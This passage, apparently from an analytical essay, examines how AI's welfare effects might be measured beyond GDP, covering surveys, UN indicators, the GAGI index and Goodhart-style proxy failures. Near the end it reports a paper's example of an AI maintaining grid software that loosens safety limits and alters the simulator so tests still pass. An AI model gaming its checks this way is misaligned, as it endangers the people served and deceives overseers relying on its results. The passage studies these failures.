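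The total also depends on the survey's cap of $500, the highest amount it offered. Twelve per cent of respondents turned down $500, and counting them at $500 each would add $60 to the mean. The researchers call the cap conservative, and in one sense it is, but the fitted curve falls so slowly that the mean would be infinite without one. Raising the cap to $1,000 on the same curve would increase the mean to about $200 and the total to nearly $280 billion, with no change in how much people value chatbots.

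The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. William Nordhaus, whom the paper cites, estimated that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. The July 2026 update of *What is Generative AI Worth?* puts the yearly surplus at $183 billion, up 58% on July 2025. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users.

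### Paid to leave Facebook

The chatbot surveys did not require anyone to give up a chatbot, but in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Beforehand, users wanted a median of about $100 and a mean of about $180 to leave. The researchers then randomly chose which of the users willing to leave for $102 would do so.

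Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news but reported slightly higher wellbeing, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. By the method behind GDP-B, a typical user had still lost something worth about $100.

Some of the asking price was probably due to habit, because after the month away people used Facebook less and wanted up to 14% less money to give it up again. But they still asked for at least 86% of the original price once they knew what a month without Facebook was like. A defender of willingness to accept could fairly say that they had confirmed most of their original valuation. They may have cared about news or hearing from distant friends, even if neither made them happier.

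A second experiment is more damaging to the method. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of more than 1,000 American college students. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, and $47 to leave Instagram. The same users would have paid $28 and $10, respectively, to have other students at their university leave along with them. They valued their own access mainly because everyone else had it. Adding up the individual prices therefore gives a large benefit, even though the users saw the platforms as a loss.

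Chatbots are less of a trap than Instagram, since asking one for a recipe doesn't leave anyone's friends out. But 49% of the users surveyed in March 2026 used AI for work, and they valued it more than otherwise similar people who didn't. An employee who gives up her chatbot while her colleagues keep theirs will look slow. The survey offered each person that deal, so part of the $124.50 may be compensation for falling behind. If all her colleagues stopped too, she wouldn't fall behind, but the firm would lose whatever the chatbots really added. *What is Generative AI Worth?* acknowledges that it leaves out such side effects, including addiction and the loss of expertise.

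### What workers do with the time they save

GDP can also miss benefits that people get at work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the past week said that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. But workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Workers mostly used the saved time to rest during the working day. Their employers' output hardly changed, so productivity statistics would barely reflect the benefit.

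Survey respondents also reported which tasks gave them a sense of achievement. With the same output and hours, a worker can be better off if AI takes over drudgery and leaves her more time for work she finds fulfilling. A teacher could be worse off, though, if software drafts the lessons she enjoys planning and leaves her with the forms. The share of time people spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others, and a few tasks, such as handling customers' complaints, took longer with AI.

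Job satisfaction rose slightly with time saved, even when output stayed flat. A user with the average time saving would gain about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to +5. These are all workers' own estimates, and 36% of users said their output had fallen.

Suh and Oh conclude that statistics may understate what AI does for workers. They add that turning the time AI saves into output will probably require changes such as performance incentives. Those incentives would raise measured productivity by taking away the rest time that made workers more satisfied. An employer who set an AI system to maximise output per hour would have the same effect, and the national figures would improve while workers lost the benefit.

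### Abundance that drops out of GDP

GDP growth could leave out far larger gains if products became very cheap. In *Is productivity growth becoming irrelevant?*, Adair Turner imagines a world in 2100 where solar-powered robots, built by other robots, supply most of what people need. Their products would be so cheap that they would make up a trivial part of GDP. Because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, even rapid improvements in food or medicine would barely move the total.

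Diane Coyle gives historical examples of the same process in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). In the middle of the nineteenth century, a worker had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, but by the late twentieth century it took less than half a second. A modern economy can't run without electricity, yet electricity generation accounts for only about 2% of British GDP. Printing accounts for 0.5%. If AI succeeds, she expects it to become cheap and make up a small share of GDP too.

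Coyle and Turner differ over what would make up the rest of GDP. Coyle thinks that growth comes from meeting new human needs, and she criticises most economic studies of AI for examining how much more it can produce but not what people want. As machine-made work becomes almost free, she expects value to shift towards trust, relationships and things made by hand. Turner expects much of GDP to consist of contests in which one person's gain is another's loss. In one of his examples, 50 farmers become able to feed a society that used to need 100. If 25 of the other 50 become criminals and 25 become police officers, measured output rises but nobody is better off. His strongest example is rent, whose share of the British economy rose from 6% to 12% after 1985. When people bid against each other for the same houses, GDP can rise without anyone getting more room.

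Turner's argument therefore supports only half of the optimistic view. In the 2100 he imagines, people live very well and GDP understates their welfare. But GDP no longer tracks their welfare either, because it now moves with rent, royalties and legal fees. He also warns that free goods cannot make up for inequality, since people can't pay rent with consumer surplus, such as the $500 or more that a chatbot might be worth to its user.

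Coyle's reply to the pessimists is more convincing as an account of the past than as a guarantee about the future. Growth kept benefiting people after scribes and lamplighters lost their trades because most people could still earn money doing work that printing presses and power stations couldn't. But GDP counts a want only when someone pays to satisfy it. If AI could do nearly all paid work, a person without savings would want as much as before, but GDP would include only what she could buy with whatever allowance she received.

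## The view that the targets themselves should be replaced

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the economy was directed at the wrong goal, GDP growth, long before anyone handed work to AI, and that better machines will only intensify the pursuit of growth. They reject Kulveit and colleagues' view that the economy serves people fairly well today because it depends on them, and Coyle's expectation that growth will keep following what people want. They doubt that anyone can align AI with human values inside an economy that isn't aligned with those values itself.

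### The post-growth case

Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that energy and material use rises roughly in step with production, that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

AI makes the first reason more urgent. If it sets off the explosive growth that some forecasters expect, O'Neill and colleagues think the environmental damage could be catastrophic, even if AI also makes production more efficient. They point to the rebound effect. For example, if a data centre halves the electricity it needs for each query, and people respond to the lower price by sending three times as many queries, total electricity use rises by half.

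Their main proposal is to replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several minimum needs at once, within limits, without pushing any one goal to the extreme. A company that runs a city's water supply for profit will sell as much water as it can at the highest price it can get. A satisficing company would have to supply every household with enough water, keep the river above a set level and keep bills below a set share of income, and it could not make up for a dry river with very low bills.

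O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need in areas such as health, education and work. Its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" is less likely to get out of control than one tasked with maximising GDP.

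Under this view, governments would cap or heavily tax the energy that data centres use. With a cap at today's level, a data centre that halved its electricity per query could at most double its queries. AI companies would become non-profits or cooperatives, or governments would develop AI jointly, just as European countries research particle physics together at CERN. Developers would put tools that people control ahead of agents that act for them. A job guarantee would pay people for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support.

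The last of these responds to a finding by O'Neill and colleagues themselves, who compared 417 occupations using two sets of estimates of how easily machines could do each job. On the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs were the ones people found least satisfying and meaningful. On the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, that relationship weakened or even reversed, with teachers and therapists among those newly exposed. The estimates describe what machines might do, and employers may choose not to automate those jobs. Still, it is harder to see automation as freeing people from drudgery if machines are now better suited to other work.

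### Objections to the remedy

Many economists would dispute the second reason for opposing growth. Stevenson and Wolfers found no income beyond which wellbeing stopped rising. Oparina and colleagues report a null result for rich countries, but it is too imprecise to overturn that finding. If extra income still makes people's lives better, a rich country that gives up growth also gives up those gains in wellbeing.

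The first reason supports limits on damage better than it supports an end to growth. If a cap on emissions holds, emissions stay below it whether GDP rises or falls. Taxes on pollution are also standard economics, and many people who favour growth recommend them. So a reader can accept these limits and taxes, which are the best part of the programme, without calling for an end to growth.

O'Neill and colleagues warn against "training AI on the idea of endless economic growth", but firms give AI much narrower goals. A shop owner in a country with no growth would still want the shop's recommender to sell more than the shop next door, and the harm to customers would be the same. The proposals about ownership would do more here than the proposals about growth, because they change what the shop is run for. But ownership rules are hard to keep when the work is expensive. OpenAI, for example, began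 as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-seeking arm in 2019 to raise money for computing.

Satisficing forbids trading one threshold against another, so it cannot rank the available choices when none of them meets every threshold. O'Neill and colleagues themselves report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people lack essentials. In their illustration of how AI might develop, it improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. To judge whether that is better than the world without AI, somebody would have to weigh the gains against the losses.

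O'Neill and colleagues address one old objection, that no planner could do the calculations needed to run an economy without markets. They reply that advanced AI might be able to, and might then match resources to people's needs through free public services. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 version of the objection was more about knowledge than arithmetic. People often discover what they want only when they have to give something up for it, and if a planner asks them, they have a reason to exaggerate. An AI assistant with detailed information about its user could perhaps report her needs more accurately than she would, but the planner would then rely on the kind of delegation that O'Neill and colleagues want to limit.

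The hardest part is the transition. If a country caps its computing alone, the work will move abroad, which is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. Joint international development would remove that pressure if the leading countries agreed to it, but O'Neill and colleagues don't explain why those countries would agree.

### The UN's 31 indicators

The United Nations has taken a milder approach, keeping GDP and adding other figures beside it. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, member states asked for "a limited number of country-owned and universally applicable indicators" to complement GDP. In May 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 14 experts to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. A year later, in *Counting What Counts* (2026), the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts.

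| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income per person; healthy life expectancy; life satisfaction; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%; women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of buildings and machines; trust in other people; natural assets |

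Nearly half of them come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015, which means many countries already collect the data. The list draws on all three accounts of welfare. Disposable income affects how far people can satisfy their preferences, life satisfaction measures reported wellbeing, and reading skills and safe streets are close to capabilities.

The experts write that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic". Their dashboard would detect some of what the pessimists fear. In the imaginary economy where output rises tenfold and household consumption only doubles, household disposable income would show how little of the growth had reached people. If a few thousand owners took most of the gains, the wealth share of the richest 1% would show that. But none of the 31 indicators would show a loss of influence among people who were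 still comfortable. The list has no labour share and no measure of how many decisions AI systems make. The closest indicator is the proportion of people with computing skills, which the experts concede doesn't fully capture digital opportunity and risk.

They also acknowledge that several of the indicators arrive two to four years late, while GDP comes out every quarter. The figures on violence by intimate partners cover nearly 80% of countries, but only for 2018. With a four-year delay, a government might not learn how AI affected its people in 2026 until 2030.

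Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed the published reactions and found wide agreement that GDP is not enough, but little agreement on what should come next. Some commentators thought 31 indicators were too many to act on, and several expected policymakers to fall back on GDP unless someone offered them an equally simple number. Others pointed to poor countries' weak statistical offices or to thin coverage of biodiversity. Similar efforts have had limited political effect before. The experts name countries where wellbeing measures have lasted, such as New Zealand and Ireland, which built them into their budgets. These cases show that governments can adopt such measures, but they aren't evidence that doing so improved anyone's life.

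Member states began talks on 7 May 2026, led by Spain and Guyana. By late June Guyana had withdrawn, and governments were disagreeing about the purpose of the talks. AOSIS (2026), the alliance of small island states, insisted that governments should assess the report without endorsing it, and that any framework should stay voluntary. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, wanted the new measures to inform decisions about who gets cheap loans and technical help. A paper that drew on more than 160 submissions followed in September. According to the United Nations (2026), opinion remains split over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, and are meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Meanwhile, Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators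 to its own data, and the UK already tracks 59 wellbeing indicators.

### A single index, worked through

Those who want one number have several to choose from, including GDP-B and the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index meant for watching the effects of automation. GAGI stands for Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index, and anyone can compute it from three public series:

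GAGI = [(1 − G) × Y ÷ P] ÷ [(1 − G₀) × Y₀ ÷ P₀]

Here Y is GDP per person in constant 2015 dollars and P is the consumer price index. G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. A subscript 0 marks the value in 2010, so every country starts at 1.

If you repeatedly pick two people at random and record the lower of their two incomes, the average of the recorded incomes equals average income times (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient. The measure therefore rises when everyone gets richer, and it responds more to gains at the bottom than at the top.

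Take two countries that both start with GDP of $40,000 per person and a Gini of 0.30. In country A, GDP grows to $50,000, but the Gini rises to 0.44, which is like going from nearly Danish inequality to more than American. In country B, GDP grows only to $44,000 and the Gini doesn't change. With stable prices:

Country A: (0.56 × $50,000) ÷ (0.70 × $40,000) = 1.00

Country B: (0.70 × $44,000) ÷ (0.70 × $40,000) = 1.10

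A has done better by GDP, which grew 25% there and 10% in B. Only B has made any progress by GAGI, so the index is working as intended up to this point.

If all prices and money incomes in country B also rise by 25%, its people can buy exactly what they could before, but P goes from 100 to 125 and B's score falls to 0.88. The formula counts inflation twice, since GDP in constant dollars already excludes price rises. Kandasamy anticipates this objection and replies that the two adjustments use different baskets, because the first covers what a country produces and the second covers what its households buy. That is a good reason to correct for the difference between the baskets, which is usually small. GAGI instead adjusts for all consumer inflation a second time, so an economy with 2% growth, 2% inflation and steady inequality would score 1.00 for ever.

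Kandasamy finds that GDP per person has grown faster than GAGI in every G7 country since 2010, and that the gap has widened since 2022, as companies invested heavily in AI. The gap is largest in the US. Italy and Japan have nearly flat GAGI and little AI investment. He contrasts them with Denmark and Sweden, where GAGI has been stable despite large numbers of industrial robots. He attributes this stability to their spending on helping people into work, which is 2.05% of GDP in Denmark and 1.27% in Sweden, compared with 0.10% in the US.

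Kandasamy writes that the widening coincides with the spread of generative AI, "though not, on this evidence alone, demonstrated to be caused by" it, and he also mentions the after-effects of COVID. Judging by his own figures, inflation may be a simpler explanation. The rise in the American Gini from 40.0 to 41.8 on a scale of 100 lowers GAGI by 3%, while the 24.6% rise in American consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers it by 20%. Inflation was high across the G7 in the years after 2022, and because GAGI subtracts inflation twice, it would have diverged from GDP then even without generative AI. Kandasamy expected inequality to account for most of the gap, but he hadn't yet tested this by running the version with a single inflation adjustment.

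His projections have the same problem. In the favourable scenario, governments bring inequality down and hold it there while GDP grows by 1.8% a year and prices rise by 2.5%. GAGI still drifts downwards once inequality stops falling.

A corrected GAGI, with one adjustment for prices, would be a reasonable summary of income and its distribution among households. But it would still start from GDP, so it would count output that never reaches households. If GDP per person rose tenfold, mostly in data centres, and the Gini among households stayed the same, the corrected index would also rise tenfold. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP sketched two indices, one of which avoids this problem by adjusting household disposable income for inequality.

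### Who sets the weights

Any index sets a rate of trade-off between the things it combines. In GAGI, at the current American level of inequality, one more point on the Gini cancels out about 1.7% of growth in GDP per person. That rate comes from the choice of formula rather than a public vote, and a different measure of inequality would give another. The Human Development Index gives its three parts equal weight, which the UN's experts call "essentially arbitrary". Asking the public or a panel to choose the weights makes the judgement explicit, but the result depends on whom one asks and how. Researchers can also infer weights from what correlates with higher life satisfaction, but they must then assume that welfare is life satisfaction.

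The experts failed to agree on an index of their own. The second index they sketched builds on the first and lowers a country's income figure when its health or environment falls short of a benchmark. They admit that for most of these areas nobody has yet worked out weights that reflect what people want.

A dashboard leaves the choice to whoever reads the figures. According to a United Nations transcript, Lustig told governments at the launch that a dashboard can't show whether overall wellbeing is getting better or worse when its indicators move in different directions. With 31 indicators, some will nearly always be improving, and a minister can choose which to talk about. Sometimes it isn't clear which direction is an improvement. For example, one indicator is the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care. The woman who gave up her job to look after her father would raise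 it, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether she wanted to.

A dashboard still seems the better choice for human readers, because it makes disagreements about welfare visible and voters can argue about them. But an AI system choosing between two policies needs a rule for ranking their results. Whoever gives it the 31 indicators as a goal has to supply weights or thresholds, or the system will end up with some that nobody chose.

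### AI systems with broader goals

Researchers have tried giving AI a broader goal in simulated economies. The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020, set income taxes in one such economy. Simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A separate AI system chose the tax rate for each income band and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Its goal was equality times productivity, with equality measured as one minus a rescaled Gini and productivity as total income. Apart from prices, this is almost the same as GAGI. The system scored about 16% higher on this goal than a standard formula from tax economics.

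The workers in the simulation were learning too, and some learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low earnings. The AI's tax schedule still outperformed the alternatives. But its goal counted income and ignored effort, so an outcome in which everyone worked to exhaustion would score well as long as they all earned the same.

Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let people define the goal by voting. In their 2022 "democratic AI" experiment, four players started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. The researchers used simulated players, modelled on real ones, to train an AI system to find the rule for dividing the fund that would win the most votes. The resulting rule rewarded players for the share of their own money they put in, so a poor player who gave nearly everything did well, while players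 who kept most of their money got very little back. Real players preferred this rule to the standard alternatives, including an equal split and a payout in proportion to each contribution.

This result is striking because nobody had defined fairness for the system. But the system could win votes only by sharing out money, and one that could also talk to the voters might win votes more easily by persuading them. Voting also protects minorities poorly. If three poor players can outvote one rich player, treating the rich player fairly does little to maximise votes.

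Both lines of work have successors from 2025. The LLM Economist, by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaces the simple workers with up to a hundred language models playing people whose incomes and backgrounds match US census data. Another language model proposes tax rates and learns from how the workers respond. Its taxes raised the workers' total welfare above what the standard tax formula achieved, and letting the workers vote raised it further. However, the workers' preferences come from written descriptions, and language models judge how satisfied the workers are. The experiment therefore shows that one model can find taxes that suit people as other models simulate them.

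Koster and colleagues returned to real players with a game about a shared pool of resources that runs out unless players give something back. This time the AI had a narrower goal, to maximise the total return to all players, which did not include equality. It still shared more equally than other rules and produced a larger total, because when players received nothing, they had nothing to give back and the pool shrank. That fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of why today's economy serves people. If the pool had refilled by itself, the total would have been the same however the AI divided it, and nothing in its goal would have favoured equality.

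### Gaming a broader target

The AI systems in these experiments had little chance to game their targets, because the researchers measured incomes and votes perfectly. Governments can't do that, and several of the UN's indicators would be easy to game. The cheapest way to lower the share of people below a poverty line, for example, is to give small sums to those just under the line and nothing to the poorest. Another indicator is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, which a planner could raise by moving remote villagers to a town instead of building roads. A third is people's satisfaction with their last experience of public services, which an office could improve by discouraging difficult applicants from applying. Shame might stop an official from using these tricks, but a system that searches thousands of policies for the best score would find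 them simply because they score well.

A broader target makes cheating harder, because a trick that improves one figure may worsen another. Neglecting the poorest would show up in the UN's index of overlapping deprivations, and villagers who hated the town might report lower life satisfaction. This works only while someone measures the other figures independently and soon enough to notice. It also works better when little depends on the result. If the indicators help decide who receives cheap loans, as the Group of 77 wants, some governments will have a reason to look worse off than they are.

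Broadening the target mostly shifts the gaming to whatever is still unmeasured or badly measured, though there is less of this than when GDP is the only target. The experts want a standing group to review the indicators regularly, and formal work on incomplete objectives also supports revising them. But a review can only respond to harm that already shows up in the data, and an AI system could pursue the old indicators for two to four years before those data arrive.

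## When optimising an incomplete measure makes people worse off

Employers had trouble with incomplete targets long before AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Pessimists about AI tend to see this kind of harm as inevitable, while optimists think it happens only in some cases and that good management can avoid it. Economists and computer scientists have built models to find out when it happens.

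### Paying for what is easy to count

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others more costly to her. Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × k

Here B₁ is what another unit of measured work is worth to the employer, B₂ is what a unit of unmeasured work is worth, and k is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose each extra call a call-centre worker closes is worth $3, and she gives up half a unit of patient help to close it. If a unit of help is worth $4, the best bonus is $1 a call. If it is worth $8, the formula gives minus $1, so any bonus does harm.

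In the model, a fixed wage can work because people don't mind working up to a point and will divide that effort as asked. Firms often make little use of bonuses. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned stores typically received no bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees have a reason to protect their store's long-term value because they own it, while a manager on a sales bonus would have no such reason.

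Software that only maximises closed calls has no equivalent of a fixed wage. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that an AI system, unlike an employee, has no values of its own that could conflict with its employer's. That removes one source of conflict, but also the care that an employee gives without being paid for it. Language models may be different, since they learn from human writing and can follow broad instructions.

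Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the job. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A firm could apply this by giving the measurable tasks to AI and the rest to people. But some jobs can't be split, because whoever handles a phone call, for example, has to be both quick and patient.

In that 2026 paper, firms automate a task once software that works towards a measurable goal costs less than the wage. People can afford to check the result only if checking costs less than they are willing to pay. Where automation is cheap and checking is expensive, the unmeasured part of the work may get worse without anyone noticing.

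### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures of targets by their cause.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a chain promotes the manager whose shop sold most last year, 20% above the average. If half the variation in sales is luck, her shop will on average be only 10% above it next year. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but here it only makes the gain smaller than it looked. The problem is worse when huge errors are fairly common. If a typing mistake sometimes adds three zeros to a shop's sales, the top shop will nearly always be one with a typing mistake, and its manager may be no better than anyone else. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) think that strongly optimising a proxy in general-purpose AI will plausibly bring less of what developers want. They argue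 that better outcomes need narrow conditions, but this argument is weaker evidence than measurements of real systems' errors would be.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where it used to work. A video service might find that people who watch for two hours a day are more satisfied than people who watch for one. But a recommender that keeps raising viewing time will lead some people to watch for nine hours, which the finding doesn't cover. Similarly, Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that a real statistical regularity can depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The correlation between GDP and welfare, for example, comes from economies that needed people to work.

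In causal failure, someone changes the measure without changing the outcome it was meant to track. Companies that answer emails within an hour may have happier customers because they employ enough staff. A company that installs instant automatic replies will match their response times, but its customers will still be waiting for help.

Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. When a booking site ranks hotels by their reviews, some hotels buy fake ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also retell the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

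### A model in which the harm is guaranteed

None of these failures has to leave people worse off than when the optimising began. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which optimisation must make people worse off. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better for her, but limited resources prevent her from having as much as she likes of everything. She gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise it. Her welfare is how far the world satisfies her preferences.

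Their example is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the wellbeing of the community (D). Welfare is A + B + C + D. The sum of the four attributes' squares cannot exceed 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the platform starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. The system maximises only A + B, raising the two evenly while C and D fall together.

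| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete proxy raises welfare at first, because the platform had too little of A and B. Welfare peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls. By the time the proxy reaches 14, all the gains have been lost, and welfare falls by almost 1.9 during the proxy's last 0.14 of increase. A manager who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

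Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted attribute, C, were still above its minimum. The system could improve the proxy by taking a little from C and using the freed resources to raise A, which the proxy includes, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

People can still end up better off than they were before. If a badly run platform started with all four attributes at 3, its welfare would be 12, and even unlimited pressure on A + B would raise it to 14.1.

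The second theorem gives the condition for guaranteed harm. Optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually push welfare below any given level, however low, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of welfare, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

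The proof starts with the possible states in which welfare is at least at the chosen level. Because this set is compact, one of these states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower a neglected attribute a little and use the resources to raise the score further. An optimiser that keeps going will therefore exceed the highest score in the set, and welfare must then be below the chosen level.

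A factory can illustrate this, unlike the platform, whose attributes stop at zero. Suppose the factory makes goods worth 10√H by emitting H units of smoke, and each unit of smoke does one unit of harm, so that welfare is 10√H − H. Welfare is highest at 25 units of smoke, when the goods are worth 50 and welfare is 25. Beyond that, more smoke keeps raising the value of the goods but lowers welfare. At 100 units, the goods are worth 100 and welfare is zero. At 400 units, the goods are worth 200 and welfare is −200.

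### Including everything, with the wrong weights

Measuring everything people care about, as the UN's 31 indicators try to do, may not solve the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* for proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant's AI system optimises a measure that includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With some weightings, the system still buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

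How much this matters depends on the size of the error and on which combinations are possible. On the content platform, optimising a proxy that gave C and D a third of their proper weight would bring welfare to 17.9, above the starting point, while giving them a tenth would bring it to 15.5, below the starting point. So using rough weights can be much safer than leaving attributes out, at least where the possible combinations form a smooth curve like this one.

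Cross and colleagues also show that a system's values can match people's in almost every case and still lead to disaster. In a railway example, the AI system ranks three of four switch settings just as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. They acknowledge that they have shown only that such values are possible, not that training is likely to produce them.

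### Whether real economies meet the conditions

Optimising an incomplete measure is guaranteed to make people worse off only if the attributes they value compete for resources, the optimisation never stops, and the neglected attributes can fall very low. None of these conditions always holds.

Attributes often help each other. A restaurant that wants to sell meals next year needs satisfied diners this year, and a factory with human workers needs them healthy enough to come in. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that AI will remove many of these links. Economic growth can also loosen the limit on resources. If the platform's limit doubled from 100 to 200, maximising A + B would bring welfare to 20, as high as the best result under the old limit, even with C and D at zero. This supports the optimists only if more of one thing can make up for having none of another. Extra advertising revenue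 might make up for dull videos, but no amount would make up for a lack of breathable air.

A real factory stops expanding when another unit won't sell for what it costs to make. Human managers also stop searching for improvements when they run out of time or ideas. AI makes the search easier, so firms can optimise a proxy further before the effort stops being worthwhile. Competition takes customers away from a restaurant that serves bad food, but it also forces a factory to match a rival that saves money by polluting.

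Laws can limit how far welfare falls. If a regulator capped the factory's smoke at 36 units, the factory would produce goods worth 60 and welfare would be 24, very close to the best possible. The regulator would need to measure the smoke, but it would not need to know the exact optimum. People's ability to leave also limits the harm, because a shop cannot treat customers much worse than the shop next door does, and an employer cannot offer much less than other jobs pay.

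LaCroix asks of any AI system whom it is aligned for. A proxy can include everything that matters to a company and its customers but omit the people who live downwind, who depend on the law to protect them. The proxy and human welfare therefore need not diverge, but the conditions for divergence are common where harm falls on outsiders and no regulator measures it.

### Cheaper content, lower welfare

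Markets can also lower welfare without any single system pushing a proxy to its limit. In Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*,

 AI-made content becomes cheap and plentiful, and everyone has to search through more of it to find something good. They call this information pollution. A person who buys content of quality q at price p gets:

benefit = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

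Here θ is how much she values quality, D is the volume of AI-made content, β is how much the clutter bothers people, and η sets the scale. Publishers count their own costs and sales but not the time everyone else loses to their output, so the clutter is an externality. Some economists make a similar argument about firms that automate too many jobs.

Zhang and Zhang's main claim is that when β is above a threshold, β*, making AI content cheaper to produce lowers total welfare even though prices fall. Producers make more content, and the harm from the added clutter outweighs the gains from lower prices. People who care most about quality may leave the market. A statistician would record more content at lower prices but miss the time lost in searching.

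They sketch a proof that the threshold exists but don't calculate it, so the result can't show whether any real market has crossed it. In their baseline simulation, total welfare rises from 0.264 to 0.952 as the share of consumers who buy anything grows from 14.4% to 48.2%. The pattern of welfare rising and then falling as AI content spreads appears only when people are more sensitive to clutter. The simulation also has some unresolved problems. For example, it reports a 72% fall in the average price, but its prices and market shares imply a fall of about 42%.

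The pollution term's logarithmic shape is also doubtful, because it means each extra item does less harm than the one before. Congestion usually works the other way, with an extra car causing more delay on a busy road than on an empty one. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on this detail, though, and neither do the proposed remedies. These are a tax on each item equal to the harm it adds, and labels that help people find human work.

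### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more broadly that almost any fixed goal becomes dangerous when a sufficiently capable AI system pursues it. The paper examines goals that judge a system only by its outcomes. In its example, an AI system maintains the software for an electricity grid, with the goal of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

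An incompetent system could not do this, because one that acted at random would be unlikely to get a change to the software accepted. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of ignorance. A system that knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes is useless but fairly harmless. A very capable system that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways that leave little of value. They set a safety threshold between the levels of welfare that these two systems would produce, and call anything below it catastrophic.

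Their main theorem gives the least information about people's wishes that a goal must contain to keep expected welfare above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × [v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

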